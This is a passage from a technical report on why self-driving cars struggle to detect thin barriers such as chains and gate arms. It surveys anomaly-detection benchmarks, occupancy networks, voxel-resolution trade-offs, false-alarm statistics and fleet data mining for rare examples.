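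Companies can use their own lists, as Tesla did with its gate detector.

### What researchers have put on the road

Anomaly detection flags things that fit none of the trained classes. The first widely used road tests for it relied on cameras. Lost and Found (2016) contains images of 42 kinds of small hazards that researchers placed on five streets. Fishyscapes (2019) reused some of those images and added others with objects pasted into ordinary street scenes. SegmentMeIfYouCan (2021) has one set of web pictures showing varied objects and another showing small obstacles on real roads, some at night or in bad weather.

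CODA (2022) is more relevant to barriers because it includes traffic cones and barriers from existing driving recordings. But Nekrasov and colleagues point out that the same kinds of object may also appear in the training data. If they do, a detector can do well at recognising barriers without being good at recognising unknown objects. *SalienDet* (2023) instead withheld the labels for barriers, cones and some other classes until a second stage of training.

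Nekrasov and colleagues built STU to test lidar. For 68 recordings, they placed objects such as buckets, chairs, a surfboard and a computer monitor on quiet roads. Two more recordings contain objects they came across in traffic. Most objects are less than a metre high and return fewer than 50 lidar points on average.

*DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of test to night, rain and snow. Its objects include cardboard boxes, shopping carts, ladders and metal barriers.

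| Test set | Source of the objects | Test images or scans | Sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | Placed on roads | 1,068 | Stereo camera |
| Fishyscapes | Lost and Found images, and pasted objects | 275 and 1,000 | Camera |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan | Web pictures, and objects placed on roads | 100 and 382 | Camera |
| CODA, first version | Existing driving recordings | 1,500 | Camera and lidar |
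| STU | Mostly placed on roads | 8,022 | Lidar and eight cameras |
| DriveOSS | Placed on roads or found in traffic | 3,759 | Lidar and six cameras |

These objects are mostly compact and rest on the ground, whereas a chain is a thin line with empty space beneath it. The descriptions of STU and DriveOSS mention no chains or gate arms, and the DriveOSS results include no separate score for metal barriers. STU also leaves out objects with fewer than five lidar points, so missing them does not lower a method's score. A good score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that a car would detect a chain.

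### How the tests are scored

An anomaly detector scores each pixel or lidar point, with higher scores for more unusual points. To calculate average precision, researchers rank all the points by score. At each anomalous point, they work out what share of the points ranked that high or higher are anomalous, and then average those shares. If the only two anomalous points are ranked first and fourth, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/4) / 2, or 75%.

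To measure the false-positive rate at 95% recall, researchers lower the detector's threshold until it flags 95% of the anomalous points, then calculate the share of normal points that it also flags.

Average precision looks low on lidar tests partly because anomalous points are rare. In *ReinSeg*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) counted 87,499 among the 193.9 million points in STU's validation set, or 0.045%. A detector that ranked points at random would have an average precision of about 0.045%, so even 10% is far better than chance.

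### Scores based on confidence and energy

The simplest method needs no extra training. It takes the highest class probability that an ordinary closed-set network gives each point and subtracts it from 1. A point labelled "road" with 63% confidence gets an anomaly score of 0.37. One variant uses entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes, and another uses the highest logit.

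Confidence scores fail when the network is confidently wrong, as with the chair labelled as a vehicle. A detector that uses these scores could also miss a thin object even when the network is unsure about it. Networks are often unsure at the border between two classes, such as road and kerb, so developers have reason to filter out narrow strips of uncertain points. Such a filter could remove a chain a few pixels thick, because the chain is almost all border. The network may confidently label a low gate track as road because road surrounds it.

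Energy scores use information that softmax discards. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 10, 6 and 5 give the same probabilities as logits of 4, 0 and −1. In both cases the first class gets 97.6%. The energy is

E = −log Σ exp(z_k)

which is about −10 in the first case and −4 in the second. The higher energy shows that the network found less evidence for any class, even though its probabilities look equally confident. But if a chain's points strongly resemble a fence or the road, the energy is low and the method misses the chain.

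Yan and colleagues compared these scores on DriveOSS and found that none was consistently best. They report the probability that a random anomalous point scores higher than a random normal one, which is 50% for guessing. With the lidar network P3Former, the confidence score reached 26% and the energy score 38%, so both usually ranked normal points as more unusual than anomalies. With another network, Mask4Former3D, they reached 79% and 71%. A score that does well in a published comparison may therefore fail with a different network.

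### Reconstruction

Reconstruction methods train a second network to redraw a normal scene. The software gives it the camera image or the class labels, compares its output with the real image, and flags the places where they differ. Some versions reconstruct only the road surface. The network should be able to redraw asphalt but not a sofa, because its training images contained no sofas.

Yan and Elger (2026), in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, note that these methods tend to be slow and less suited to real-time use. They are also likely to struggle with chains. A chain one or two pixels thick changes the image about as much as a crack or a tar seam, and a slightly blurred reconstruction differs from the real image along every sharp edge. A threshold high enough to filter out cracks would probably filter out the chain too.

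### Outlier exposure

Outlier exposure gives the network examples of unusual objects during training. In the camera version, developers cut objects out of other image collections, paste them into street scenes and train the network to have low confidence in its predictions about them. They hope its confidence will also be low for objects that were not in the training data.

The result depends heavily on the examples. Li and colleagues make theirs by deforming the road in real lidar scans. Their software picks a patch of road, generates a pattern of smooth random bumps, and raises the points where the bumps are highest. It keeps the largest connected group of raised points and labels it an anomaly.

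Another experiment used points that the dataset had left without a usable class, which come mostly from things like bins, parking meters and lamps. Average precision on STU's validation set was 2% with only these points as examples and 67% with only the artificial bumps. The full method reached 74% by adding the leftover points to the bumps as uncertain examples. Treating them as uncertain kept the network from learning just to recognise bins.

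An artificial bump looks quite like a raised gate track, so this kind of training might help a detector find tracks. It looks much less like a chain, which hangs well above the road. Objects pasted into camera images are usually compact, so they don't look much like a chain either. A developer could add artificial chains to the training data, but then the test would no longer show how the network handles an object it was never taught.

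### Detectors that use language

Open-vocabulary detectors compare images with written descriptions, so an engineer can add "a chain across a driveway" to the descriptions without collecting new labels. Many of these detectors build on CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet.

Yan and Elger use CLIP to check possible obstacles on the road:

1. A segmentation network divides the image into regions, one of which covers the road.
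2. The software draws an outline around the road region, fills it in, and looks for gaps that the network did not label as road.
3. It crops the image around each gap and passes the crop to CLIP.
4. CLIP compares the crop with 19 ordinary descriptions, such as "a photo of a normal car on the road", and a few general ones, such as "an unexpected object on the road".
5. If an ordinary description scores above 80%, the software treats the gap as normal. Otherwise it marks the gap as an anomaly.

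Yan and Elger report the highest average precision among the methods they compared on Fishyscapes' Lost and Found images. But several of these steps could miss a chain. If it is only a pixel or two thick, the first network may include it in the road and leave no gap. A thicker barrier that crosses the whole road could split the road region in two. If the software then outlines each part separately, the barrier lies outside both outlines and is never passed to CLIP. A crop around a thin chain is also mostly asphalt, so CLIP might match it to the description of a road.

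*2COOOL* (2025), a workshop on hazards outside the labelled classes, suggests that broad knowledge from the web could help models identify objects that nobody labelled in driving data. It also lists distant and poorly lit hazards as an open problem, and knowing what a chain is does not help a model when the chain is barely visible in the image.

Tests of larger vision-language models include few blocked roads. *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests how well models describe the unusual event in a dashcam video. Only four of its clips fall under road obstruction and blockage, compared with 31 in which a truck hits a motorcycle. With four clips, one lucky answer changes the category's score by 25 percentage points.

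Models that also control the car may recognise an object and still fail to brake. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) tested six driving models, four of them built on vision-language models, with objects that appear in the car's path. The models reacted weakly, often barely at all. Brief extra training on edited scenes made one of them brake much more reliably, including for objects that were not in that training. This suggests that part of the problem was a lack of examples of hard braking.

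### The best results so far

Lidar scores have improved greatly since 2025. All the figures in the table are for STU's validation set.

| Method | Basis of the score | Average precision | False-positive rate at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max logit | Confidence | 2.0% | 68.8% |
| Deep ensemble | Three networks and their disagreements | 6.9% | 37.3% |
| Relative energy learning | Energy, with artificial anomalies | 10.7% | 11.6% |
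| LIDO | Typical features of each known class | 27.5% | 34.9% |
| ReinSeg | LIDO with camera images added | 35.7% | 10.6% |
| Neural Distribution Prior | Energy, with artificial anomalies and a correction for common classes | 74.2% | 1.4% |

The third method comes from *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), and the last is Li and colleagues' method. STU's hidden test set is a fairer measure because researchers cannot tune their methods to it. On that set, the average precision of Li and colleagues' method fell to 61.3% and its false-positive rate rose to 3.3%. Its average precision was still more than ten times that of the best method Nekrasov and colleagues had tested there.

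The results for whole objects are less impressive, with Li and colleagues' method finding only 26% of them in the hidden test set. This measure is strict, because an object counts as found only if the flagged and labelled points overlap by at least half, whereas a car could stop for a chair after detecting a third of it.

The same results show where the progress has been. The benchmark publishes recall, R = TP/(TP + FN), and recognition quality, Q = TP/(TP + FP/2 + FN/2), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of correctly found, falsely reported and missed objects. The number of false objects for each correct one is then

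FP/TP = 2/Q − 1 − 1/R

Max logit has an R of 26.1% and a Q of 2.1%, which gives about 89 false objects for each correct one. Li and colleagues' newer method has an R of 25.6% and a Q of 31.3%, which gives about 1.5 false objects for each correct one. It found almost the same share of the objects as max logit but raised far fewer false alarms, which makes it much more usable in a car.

Even a low false-positive rate can mean many false points. At 95% recall, ReinSeg wrongly flags 20.55 million normal points in 1,960 scans, or about 10,500 per scan, and correctly flags about 42 per scan. At Li and colleagues' validation rate of 1.4%, there would be about 1,400 false points per scan. The software still has to decide which groups of flagged points are objects. If it requires dense groups, it may discard a chain for the same reason as the noise filters described earlier.

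Results on one test set may not carry over to another. LIDO's average precision is 27.5% on STU's validation set but 4.4% on DriveOSS, even though the DriveOSS scans contain about seven times as many anomalous points each. The weather and differences in LIDO's training may each account for part of the drop.

The benefit of cameras is also unclear. Zhang and colleagues improved on LIDO by 8 percentage points, but some of that gain came from retraining the lidar network. When they trained the same added layers without images, average precision was 33.0%, so the images contributed less than 3 points. On DriveOSS, adding cameras helped some methods and made others worse.

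The camera input in ReinSeg would be of little use for detecting a chain, because the software shrinks each image to 448 pixels across. If a camera covered 120°, a chain 2 cm thick would be about 0.4 pixels thick in the image at 10 m. A developer who wanted to detect chains would have to keep much more of the original resolution, which would take more computing time.

### Why most alarms can be false

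Suppose a car meets one blocked entrance every 10,000 miles and its anomaly detector raises one false alarm every 100 miles. Over 10,000 miles, even if the detector catches the blocked entrance, only one of its 101 alarms is real. These figures are assumptions, but any detector for rare obstacles has this problem unless its false alarms are nearly as rare as the obstacles.

Requiring the alarm to persist over several scans can greatly reduce false alarms. If a false alarm has a 10% chance of recurring in each following scan, only 1% of false alarms last for three scans. The car then has one false alarm for each real one, and the extra wait is only 0.2 seconds.

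However, some false alarms have a lasting cause, like the twig in the earlier example. If a fifth of them do, about 21 remain per 10,000 miles, and only one alarm in 22 is real. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025) argues for using consecutive frames and compares 11 methods on image sequences. Most tests score each image or scan separately. Nekrasov and colleagues also scored single scans, although STU contains whole sequences.

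A second sensor can remove many persistent false alarms, because a wet patch that triggers a false alarm from lidar may not trigger one from a camera. In the table, the camera confirms 5% of the remaining false alarms and 80% of the real alarms. The last row uses location instead of the camera, and assumes that one false alarm in 20 happens while the car is turning into an entrance.

| Rule for accepting an alarm | False alarms per 10,000 miles | Share of blocked entrances reported | Share of alarms that are real |
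|---|---|---|---|
| One scan | 100 | 100% | 1% |
| Three scans, and no false alarm has a lasting cause | 1 | 100% | 50% |
| Three scans, and a fifth of false alarms have a lasting cause | 20.8 | 100% | 5% |
| The same, and the camera must confirm | 1.0 | 80% | 43% |
| The same as the third row, but only at entrances | 1.0 | 100% | 49% |

Accepting alarms only at entrances removes as many false alarms as requiring the camera to confirm them, and the car misses no blocked entrances. But the car would ignore a chain anywhere else, such as the one between two connected lots in Austin. A better design might accept weaker evidence at entrances than elsewhere.

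A developer could accept many false alarms in parking lots, where slowing to look again takes a second or two, but even one false alarm in 100 miles would be far too many if it made the car brake hard on a freeway.

The test sets are too small to show whether a detector meets such a target. At 30 mph and ten scans a second, a car records 120,000 scans in 100 miles, while STU's validation set has 1,960. If a detector raised no false alarms in those 1,960 scans, and the scans were independent, a developer could be 95% confident only that the rate was below one in about 650 scans, or one every half mile at 30 mph. To show a rate below one per 100 miles with the same confidence, the developer would have to run the detector on at least 300 miles of ordinary driving without a false alarm.

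## Systems that ask whether space is filled, not what fills it

A car can stop for an unfamiliar object by detecting that something solid is in its path, without having to identify the object as unfamiliar. An occupancy model divides the space around the car into small cubes, called voxels, and predicts whether anything fills each one. The planner then treats a chain, an armchair and a dumpster the same way, as space to stay out of.

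### Grids, free space and stereo

The idea is much older than self-driving cars. Tian, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Occ3D*, mention a related method from robotics called occupancy grid mapping, which goes back to sonar experiments in 1985. The robot keeps a score for each cell of a grid and updates it after every measurement:

new score = old score + log(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the probability that the cell is filled, given only the latest measurement. An echo from the cell raises the score, and a beam that passes through the cell lowers it.

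This rule handles chains badly. At 10 m, a lidar with points 3.5 cm apart in both directions sends about 130 beams through the face of a 40 cm voxel. If one row hits the chain, about 11 beams return an echo and 120 pass through. If an echo means p = 70% and a passing beam means p = 40%, the score ends near −39, which indicates that the voxel is almost certainly empty. Counting a voxel as filled after a single echo would keep the chain, but also every stray reflection.

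Camera systems commonly used free-space estimation, which marks the parts of an image that show drivable road. According to 42HOW's *Tesla FSD Occupancy Network Explained* (2022), about two pixels near the horizon determine the depth of a large area. With the 3,840-pixel camera from the earlier example, mounted 1.5 m above the road, one pixel covers about 4 cm of road at 10 m but 3.6 m at 100 m. 42HOW also notes that a flat map of the road cannot represent an obstacle that hangs above it, such as a gate arm.

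Stereo obstacle detection also works without classifying objects, because it flags anything that rises above the road surface. But two cameras mounted side by side cannot reliably measure the distance to a horizontal chain.

### How an occupancy model works

In August 2022, Ashok Elluswamy of Tesla called occupancy networks "our approach to solve general obstacle detection", according to Teslarati. *OPUS-V2* (2026) notes that research on them grew quickly after Tesla's AI Day that year.

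The network usually takes images from cameras all around the car, and some versions add lidar or radar. It converts this input into a 3D grid of voxels and predicts the probability that each one is filled. A common research grid covers 80 by 80 m to a height of 6.4 m, with 640,000 voxels measuring 40 cm on each side. The planner then rejects any path on which the car's body would pass through filled voxels.

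Many of these models also predict what fills a voxel, which can bring back the class-list problem. Suppose a model gives a voxel with a chain in it a 40% chance of being free, 25% of being a barrier, 20% of being some other structure and 15% of being vegetation. Software that uses only the most likely answer treats the voxel as free and drives on, even though the chances of it being filled add up to 60%. *CGOcc* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) separates the two questions by first estimating the probability that the voxel is filled and then dividing that probability among the classes.

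### Labels from accumulated lidar scans

People cannot label 640,000 voxels by hand for every moment of a recording. Tian and colleagues built their labels mostly automatically, from lidar recordings in which people had already labelled some of the objects:

1. The software combines the lidar points from a whole recording. It handles moving objects separately so that they do not smear.
2. It gives each unlabelled point the most common label among its nearest labelled neighbours, then reconstructs surfaces to fill holes.
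3. It traces a ray from the lidar to each point. A voxel that reflects a ray counts as filled, one that rays only pass through counts as free, and one that no ray reaches counts as unobserved.
4. It compares the grid with labelled camera images and frees any voxels in front of the surface that the image shows.

Combining scans makes a large difference. On part of Waymo's public dataset, labels from a single scan matched 8.5% of the image pixels that showed vehicles, while the full process matched 91%.

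Occ3D also has a "general object" class for objects, such as rubbish bins, that fall outside its named classes. This lets developers train systems on objects that ordinary detectors ignore, though someone still has to measure those objects well enough to mark the voxels they occupy.

### Scores for barriers and unnamed objects

Researchers score these models by intersection over union (IoU). For each class, they divide the number of voxels correctly given that label by the number that have it in the prediction, the reference or both. The table shows results as percentages on Occ3D's version of the nuScenes recordings. The second row comes from *Dr.Occ* (2026), which added its method to an existing model.

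| Model | Unnamed objects | Barriers | Traffic cones | Cars | Road surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Occ, from Tian and colleagues (2023) | 8.1 | 39.3 | 21.1 | 42.2 | 53.3 |
| COTR with Dr.Occ (2026) | 14.0 | 53.0 | 35.7 | 54.9 | 83.8 |
| CGOcc (2026) | 10.5 | 37.2 | 17.5 | 47.8 | 63.8 |

Dr.Occ combines several camera frames, while CGOcc does not model time, so the rows are not a fair comparison of their designs. Barriers score nearly as well as cars in the first two rows and about 11 points below cars in the third. The class for unnamed objects, which is meant to cover unexpected obstacles, scores far worse than either in every row and is one of the weakest classes.

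These scores understate how well the models avoid obstacles. A model that places a barrier one voxel thick 40 cm too far away scores zero, while the same error along the length of a car 11 voxels long still scores 83%. A planner would stop for both. Labeling an unnamed object as a building also counts as an error, although the self-driving car would still avoid it. The class scores do not include the more important figure, which is the share of unnamed objects whose space the model reports as empty.

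Other experiments show that such omissions happen. *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to add 26 kinds of unfamiliar objects to street scenes. In one of these scenes, shown in the follow-up paper *ProOOD* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026), an existing model kept only a few scattered voxels of a piece of clothing. The method proposed in *ProOOD* reconstructed the clothing much more fully, but this is a single example.

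ProOOD also adds anomaly detection, but this could not recover an object that the occupancy model had missed completely, because the software gives the lowest anomaly score in the scene to every voxel it predicts to be empty.

### A chain in a 40 cm voxel

A chain 2 cm thick fills about 0.25% of a 40 cm voxel. It can still be detected, because Occ3D's rule counts a voxel as filled if it reflects a ray, however little of it is solid. But this requires that the chain isn't lost at any step of the labelling process.

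The nuScenes lidar has 32 beams spread vertically over about 40°, so they are about 22 cm apart at a distance of 10 m. At that distance, the centre of a beam would hit a horizontal chain in about 9% of scans. If the car's movement made each scan independent, 20 scans would have about an 85% chance of at least one hit. Accumulating scans can therefore capture a chain that a single scan would usually miss.

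The comparison with camera images could then delete the chain's voxels. The software follows a line from the camera through the centre of each filled voxel. With 40 cm voxels, that line meets a 2 cm chain only about once in 20 times. Otherwise the image shows the road or wall behind the chain, and the software marks the voxels in front of that surface as empty, including the chain's.

A model can learn to miss chains even when the labels are partly correct. Suppose the labels mark 30% of the voxels containing chains as filled and the rest as free, with no visible difference between the two groups. The usual training loss is lowest when the model predicts a 30% chance that such a voxel is filled. If the planner avoids only voxels with at least a 50% chance of being filled, the car ignores every chain. Lowering the threshold would help but would also add false positives.

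Scoring can reinforce the error. *LighTROcc* (2026) points out that when lidar labels are sparse, a physically reasonable prediction can be counted as a false positive. This can lead models to leave out objects that are hard to observe. For example, a model would lose points for correctly marking the space filled by an unlabelled chain.

Developers can also get labels from other sources. *An Instance-Centric Panoptic Occupancy Prediction Benchmark for Autonomous Driving* (2026) takes them from the 3D shapes in a simulator, so an object does not have to reflect a laser beam to be labeled. A developer could add chains of known thickness, though simulated images may differ from real ones. *Easy3D-Labels* (2025) trains models on labels generated by software. These labels included overhanging parts of buildings that the reference labels lacked, but training on them also made one model mistake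 more things for barriers.

A gate track poses a different problem. If the road is at height zero, Occ3D's grid has a layer of voxels from 20 cm below the road to 20 cm above it. A track 15 cm high falls in the same voxel as the road surface. That voxel is filled with or without the track, and if it is labeled "road", the grid contains nothing that would make the planner avoid it.

### What finer detail costs

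Halving the side length of a voxel multiplies the number of voxels by eight. The table covers the same 80 by 80 by 6.4 m volume and assumes the network stores 32 two-byte numbers for every voxel.

| Voxel size | Share of the voxel that a chain fills | Number of voxels | Memory for one copy of the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cm | 0.25% | 0.64 million | 0.04 GB |
| 20 cm | 1% | 5.1 million | 0.3 GB |
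| 10 cm | 4% | 41 million | 2.6 GB |
| 5 cm | 16% | 328 million | 21 GB |

Software can avoid much of this computation and memory use by skipping empty space, since about 90% of the voxels are empty according to *Dr.Occ*. The effect of using smaller voxels also depends on the rest of the network. In *OneOcc* (2025), a study of legged robots, doubling the resolution in each direction raised memory use about 5.9 times. In another robot study, *Panoramic Multimodal Semantic Occupancy Prediction for Quadruped Robots* (2026), going from 40 to 20 cm voxels increased computation by 55% but hardly changed memory use.

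Producing fine-grained labels can also take a lot of memory. Tian and colleagues made labels for Waymo's recordings at a resolution of 5 cm but ran their experiments at 40 cm. They reconstructed surfaces with a program called VDBFusion. *Dynamic GPU Voxel Grids and Voxel-sequential Processing in NanoVDB* (2026) reports that VDBFusion needed 96 GB of memory for one driving sequence at 5 cm.

Smaller voxels can lower a system's score. In the quadruped study, the average score fell from 23.3% to 18.3%. *Monocular 3D Occupancy Perception for Robots on Sidewalks via Hybrid 2D-3D Learning* (2026) reports that the score for filled space fell from 41% with 20 cm voxels to 20% with 5 cm voxels. Part of such a drop comes from a stricter test, because a 10 cm error may go undetected inside a 20 cm voxel but spans two 5 cm voxels. *MinkOcc* (2025) did find better scores with smaller voxels, but little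 further gain at 10 cm, probably because the nuScenes lidar is not precise enough.

A fine grid used only near the car would need far fewer voxels than one used everywhere. A region 10 m long, 6 m wide and 2 m high contains 960,000 voxels of 5 cm, only one and a half times as many as the whole 40 cm grid. This region is long enough to cover the 5 m a car needs to stop from 10 mph. It would have to be far longer at freeway speed, but the obstacles there, such as cones and crash cushions, are much larger than chains.

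Software can also vary the resolution to suit the shape of a surface. *Resolution Where It Counts* (2025), a paper on 3D reconstruction, uses small voxels around complex shapes and large ones on flat surfaces. With depth cameras, its method used 2 to 7.5 times less memory than other methods. This approach would help detect a chain only if the sensor picked up enough points from the chain for the software to classify the area around it as complex.

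Continuous models drop the fixed grid. *QueryOcc* (2025) predicts what is at any point the software asks about, and it did better on pedestrians and cones, which can blur or disappear in a grid seen from above. CGOcc represents the scene with up to 7,200 soft-edged blobs called Gaussians, which can be long and thin like a chain. A blob's influence at a distance d from its centre line is proportional to

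exp(−d² / 2σ²)

where σ is its half-thickness. With σ at 1 cm, the influence 10 cm away is about 2 × 10⁻²², so a voxel whose centre is 10 cm from the chain still comes out empty. A planner would have to check points much closer together. Training on 40 cm labels might also make the blobs fatter, because a thin one rarely reaches the centre of a voxel. The kind of distance field that Tesla seems to have adopted for Summon avoids this problem.

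### Filled space that a car may touch

Tall grass, exhaust fumes, spray and hanging branches also fill space. A car that avoided all of them could stop behind every idling truck on a cold morning. The software therefore still has to estimate how much damage a collision would do, as Waymo's does with its damage score. That usually requires some idea of what the object is.

A broad class name such as "vegetation" is not enough to determine whether a car can safely drive through something, because it can mean long grass or a hedge with thick stems. On SemanticKITTI, the better of ProOOD's two versions scored 28.4% for vegetation and 12.9% for tree trunks, so it would be risky to let a planner drive through anything labelled as vegetation.

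Coarse voxels create false obstacles overhead. A branch 2.1 m above the road falls in the same voxel as the top of a 1.9 m tall car. The car would clear the branch by 20 cm, but the planner may treat the path as blocked.

Random errors add up as well. A 10 m path for a car 2 m wide and 1.6 m high passes through about 500 voxels. If each empty voxel had a 0.1% chance of appearing filled, independently of the others, about 39% of clear paths would contain at least one false obstacle. A planner can avoid reacting to these by ignoring isolated filled voxels, but then it may also ignore the few scattered voxels that a model marks as filled for an unfamiliar object. Both errors are more likely farther from the car. According to *Can we Trust Unreliable Voxels?* (2026), sparse measurements at a distance lead to labels that mix up filled and empty space, and fragmented predictions can cause needless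 braking or a collision.

Knowing which space is filled now is also not enough to avoid moving gates. Some models predict future occupancy, which could help with a falling gate arm. But even a perfect occupancy model would mark the gaps in a row of cones as open.

### What companies have disclosed

Tesla has said the most about using occupancy in its cars. Elluswamy said in 2022 that Tesla used it to avoid collisions, and Tesla's change log for Summon shows that the company installed a more detailed occupancy network in 2025. Neither source gives a detection rate for thin obstacles.

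*Scene as Occupancy* (2023) also cites Mobileye, a supplier of driver assistance systems, for an approach called ViDAR, which can represent irregular shapes that do not fit a box. That citation is weaker evidence than a description of Mobileye's current software. Waymo lists objects and road elements as outputs of its main model, but it is unclear from that list whether its cars also use an occupancy model.

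Waabi, which develops self-driving trucks, has published research models that learn directly from sensor data. In *TriO*, Sykora, Biswas and colleagues (2026) use camera, lidar and radar data both as input and as the training signal, without additional human labels. They report that the model can separate any obstacle from the drivable surface. This approach avoids some of the steps that could delete a chain from the labels, but the sensors still have to pick up the chain. According to Waabi, an earlier model that learned from lidar alone found a much higher share of relevant objects than previous methods.

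### Driving models without an explicit grid

An end-to-end driving model can learn to avoid barriers without identifying them or marking the space they fill. It learns from recordings of people driving, so if those drivers always stop at closed gates, the model can learn to brake when a closed gate appears in its images.

Chains are harder to learn this way because a driver who notices one usually doesn't turn into the entrance. The recording then looks much like that of a driver who had no reason to turn in. As a result, the recordings contain few examples of a car approaching a chain and stopping, which a robotaxi has to do when its route leads to one.

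End-to-end models and models with structured outputs are also less distinct than companies' marketing suggests. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes EMMA, a Waymo research model that turns camera data directly into a planned path but can also output objects and road elements. Waymo's researchers acknowledged that its spatial reasoning was poor and that it needed a lot of computing power, so EMMA is weak evidence about the cars now on the road.

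The extra training in *ReactBench-AD* also improved one model's braking for objects outside that training, which suggests that a model can learn to stop for obstacles in general. But the result does not show how the model would respond to a barrier, such as a chain, that appears as a line one or two pixels thick across an entrance.

A developer could combine both approaches by having the end-to-end model generate a path and an occupancy model reject any path that crosses filled space. The check would be most useful if the two models had different training data. If both learned from the same recordings, in which the chain's voxels were marked as empty, they would probably make the same mistake.

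## How developers find rare barriers and train for them

Any kind of model usually needs examples of chains to learn to stop for them. Waymo's improvement process uses a Driver (the software in the car), a Simulator and a Critic, which evaluates the driving and looks for weaknesses. This process cannot begin for a chain across an entrance until the company knows that a car has hit or nearly hit one.

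### Noticing a light contact

After the April 2025 collision in Phoenix, Waymo took at least eight weeks to learn that its car had damaged a chain, according to Platform Aeronaut.

A car may barely register a low-speed collision with a chain. If a 2,200 kg car moving at 5 mph picks up a slack 4 kg chain, it slows by about 0.004 m/s. If the chain then pulls tight and a weak link breaks at 500 N, the car decelerates at about 0.2 m/s², much less than in gentle braking. An alarm sensitive enough to detect this would also go off at many bumps in the road.

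A more promising check is to compare the recorded lidar points with the space the car drove through. If a line of points stretched across the entrance and the bumper later passed through the same place, the car probably hit something. Long grass would also trigger this check, so a person or a second program would need to review the results.

In its June 2024 letter, NHTSA asked Waymo whether the car detected each collision and whether the company learned of it from a complaint or an internal process. The answers would show how many light collisions the cars fail to detect.

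Once engineers have the recording, they replay it to find the step at which the software lost the chain, because the repair depends on that step. If the network classified the chain as background, training it on more labelled examples of chains will help. More examples won't help if a noise filter deletes the chain's points before they reach the network.

### Searching the fleet's recordings

One collision provides too few examples for training, so the developer searches the fleet's recordings for similar scenes. Simple rules can find some of them. One rule might select every trip where a car stopped at an entrance that the map shows as open, and another might select every trip where the lidar recorded a line of points but the camera software detected nothing there.

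Another method is to run several networks on the same recording and look for disagreement. Haussmann, Fenzi and colleagues of NVIDIA describe one in *Scalable Active Learning for Object Detection* (2020). Active learning means letting the model help choose which recordings people label next. Their score is the mutual information

MI = H(average p) − average H(p)

where p is the probability that each network gives to an object, and H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) measures uncertainty. If two networks give a chain probabilities of 90% and 10%, the score is 0.37. If both give 50%, it is zero, because they share the same doubt. It is also zero if both give 1%, so this search misses a chain that every network confidently ignores.

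*Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (2022), by Jiang, Najibi and colleagues at Waymo, describes a way to find unusual objects. The detector represents each object as a list of numbers, x, and a second network estimates how common such a list is, as a probability density p(x). The rareness score is −log p(x), so rarer objects score higher. The software scores only objects that the detector has reported, so a missed chain gets no score.

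Their other method combines disagreement between five detectors with a filter that keeps only objects within 50 m that return more than 200 lidar points. The filter removes objects that are hard to detect because they are distant or hidden, since more training data would not help much. It would also remove most views of a chain. A lidar with points 0.2° apart would place about 85 points in one row across a 3 m chain at 10 m, so the chain would pass the filter only when the car was within a few metres of it.

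Developers can use text search to find barriers in recordings even when the car's own detector missed them. A model like CLIP turns pictures and a phrase, such as "a chain across a driveway", into embeddings, and the software returns the pictures whose embeddings are closest to the phrase's. Waymo has used Gemini, Google's family of AI models, to search its recordings for particular rare objects. A thin chain may barely change the embedding of a whole image, so searching crops of entrances should work better.

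A search can tolerate far more false alarms than a car can. Suppose 100 of a million recorded turns into entrances involve a chain, and the search finds 80 of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the other turns. Reviewers would have to watch about 10,000 clips to find the 80 chains. At ten seconds a clip, that takes about 28 hours, which is little work for 80 real examples.

Developers also get examples from remote assistants, the staff who help when a car's software is uncertain what to do. When an assistant tells a car that an entrance is closed, the developer gets a labelled example with almost no extra work. But cars request help only when they have detected a problem. Complaints from property owners cover some of the cases in which the car detected nothing.

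### What mining and resampling gain

Haussmann and colleagues tested their method against experts on the realistic task of improving detection of people and bicycles at night. Eight networks scored two million unlabelled night images, and the researchers had the 19,000 highest-scoring images labelled. Experts picked another 19,000 by hand. On test images from both selections, training on the automatically selected images improved the bicycle detection score by 5.9%, compared with 1.4% for the experts' selection.

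Some of that difference may come from testing on images that the same method selected. On images picked only by the experts, the gains were 3.2% and 2.3%, and the two methods did about equally well for people. Automatic selection therefore seems at least as good as manual selection and is much easier to scale.

In a separate experiment, the researchers started with 100,000 random images and added 200,000 in each of three rounds. The table shows the percentage scores after the last round. The overall score averages precision across five classes and several object sizes.

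| Training images | Different images | Bicycles | Cars | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 850,000 | 55.6 | 92.3 | 69.0 |
| Random choice | 700,000 | 56.5 | 92.3 | 69.2 |
| Chosen by disagreement | 700,000 | 58.0 | 91.8 | 69.5 |
| Chosen by disagreement, with repeats allowed | 402,000 | 65.3 | 91.9 | 73.2 |

Allowing repeats made the largest difference. Training on difficult images several times raised the network's bicycle score by almost ten points compared with training on everything, while its car score fell slightly. A developer who has found a few hundred chains should therefore probably use them in training much more often than they appear in the recordings, though too much repetition could make the network memorise those particular chains.

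Jiang and colleagues tested a way to improve detection of large vehicles, which are rare in Waymo's public dataset. They kept the labels for 10% of the recordings and hid the rest. Their software then chose 1,268 objects for people to label, about 3% of those with hidden labels, and an automatic program labelled the others. About 32% of the chosen objects were vehicles longer than 7 m, compared with 2.6% in a random selection. The detection score for large vehicles was 31% higher than with automatic labelling alone.

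Choosing examples the detector got wrong worked badly. The score for large vehicles was 34%, compared with 48% when the software chose rare examples, because many errors involved objects with too little visible detail. A chain is hard to classify this way because it is both rare in the recordings and hard to detect. Labels will help with the rarity, but they won't make a chain detectable at 85 m if it returns no lidar points at that distance.

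*ALBench* (2022) cautions that studies of active learning for detection use different set-ups, so their gains are not directly comparable. These two experiments also involved classes that the networks had already been trained to detect. For chains, a developer may first have to create a class and then label the chains that still count as background in old recordings.

### Waymo's dataset of rare scenes

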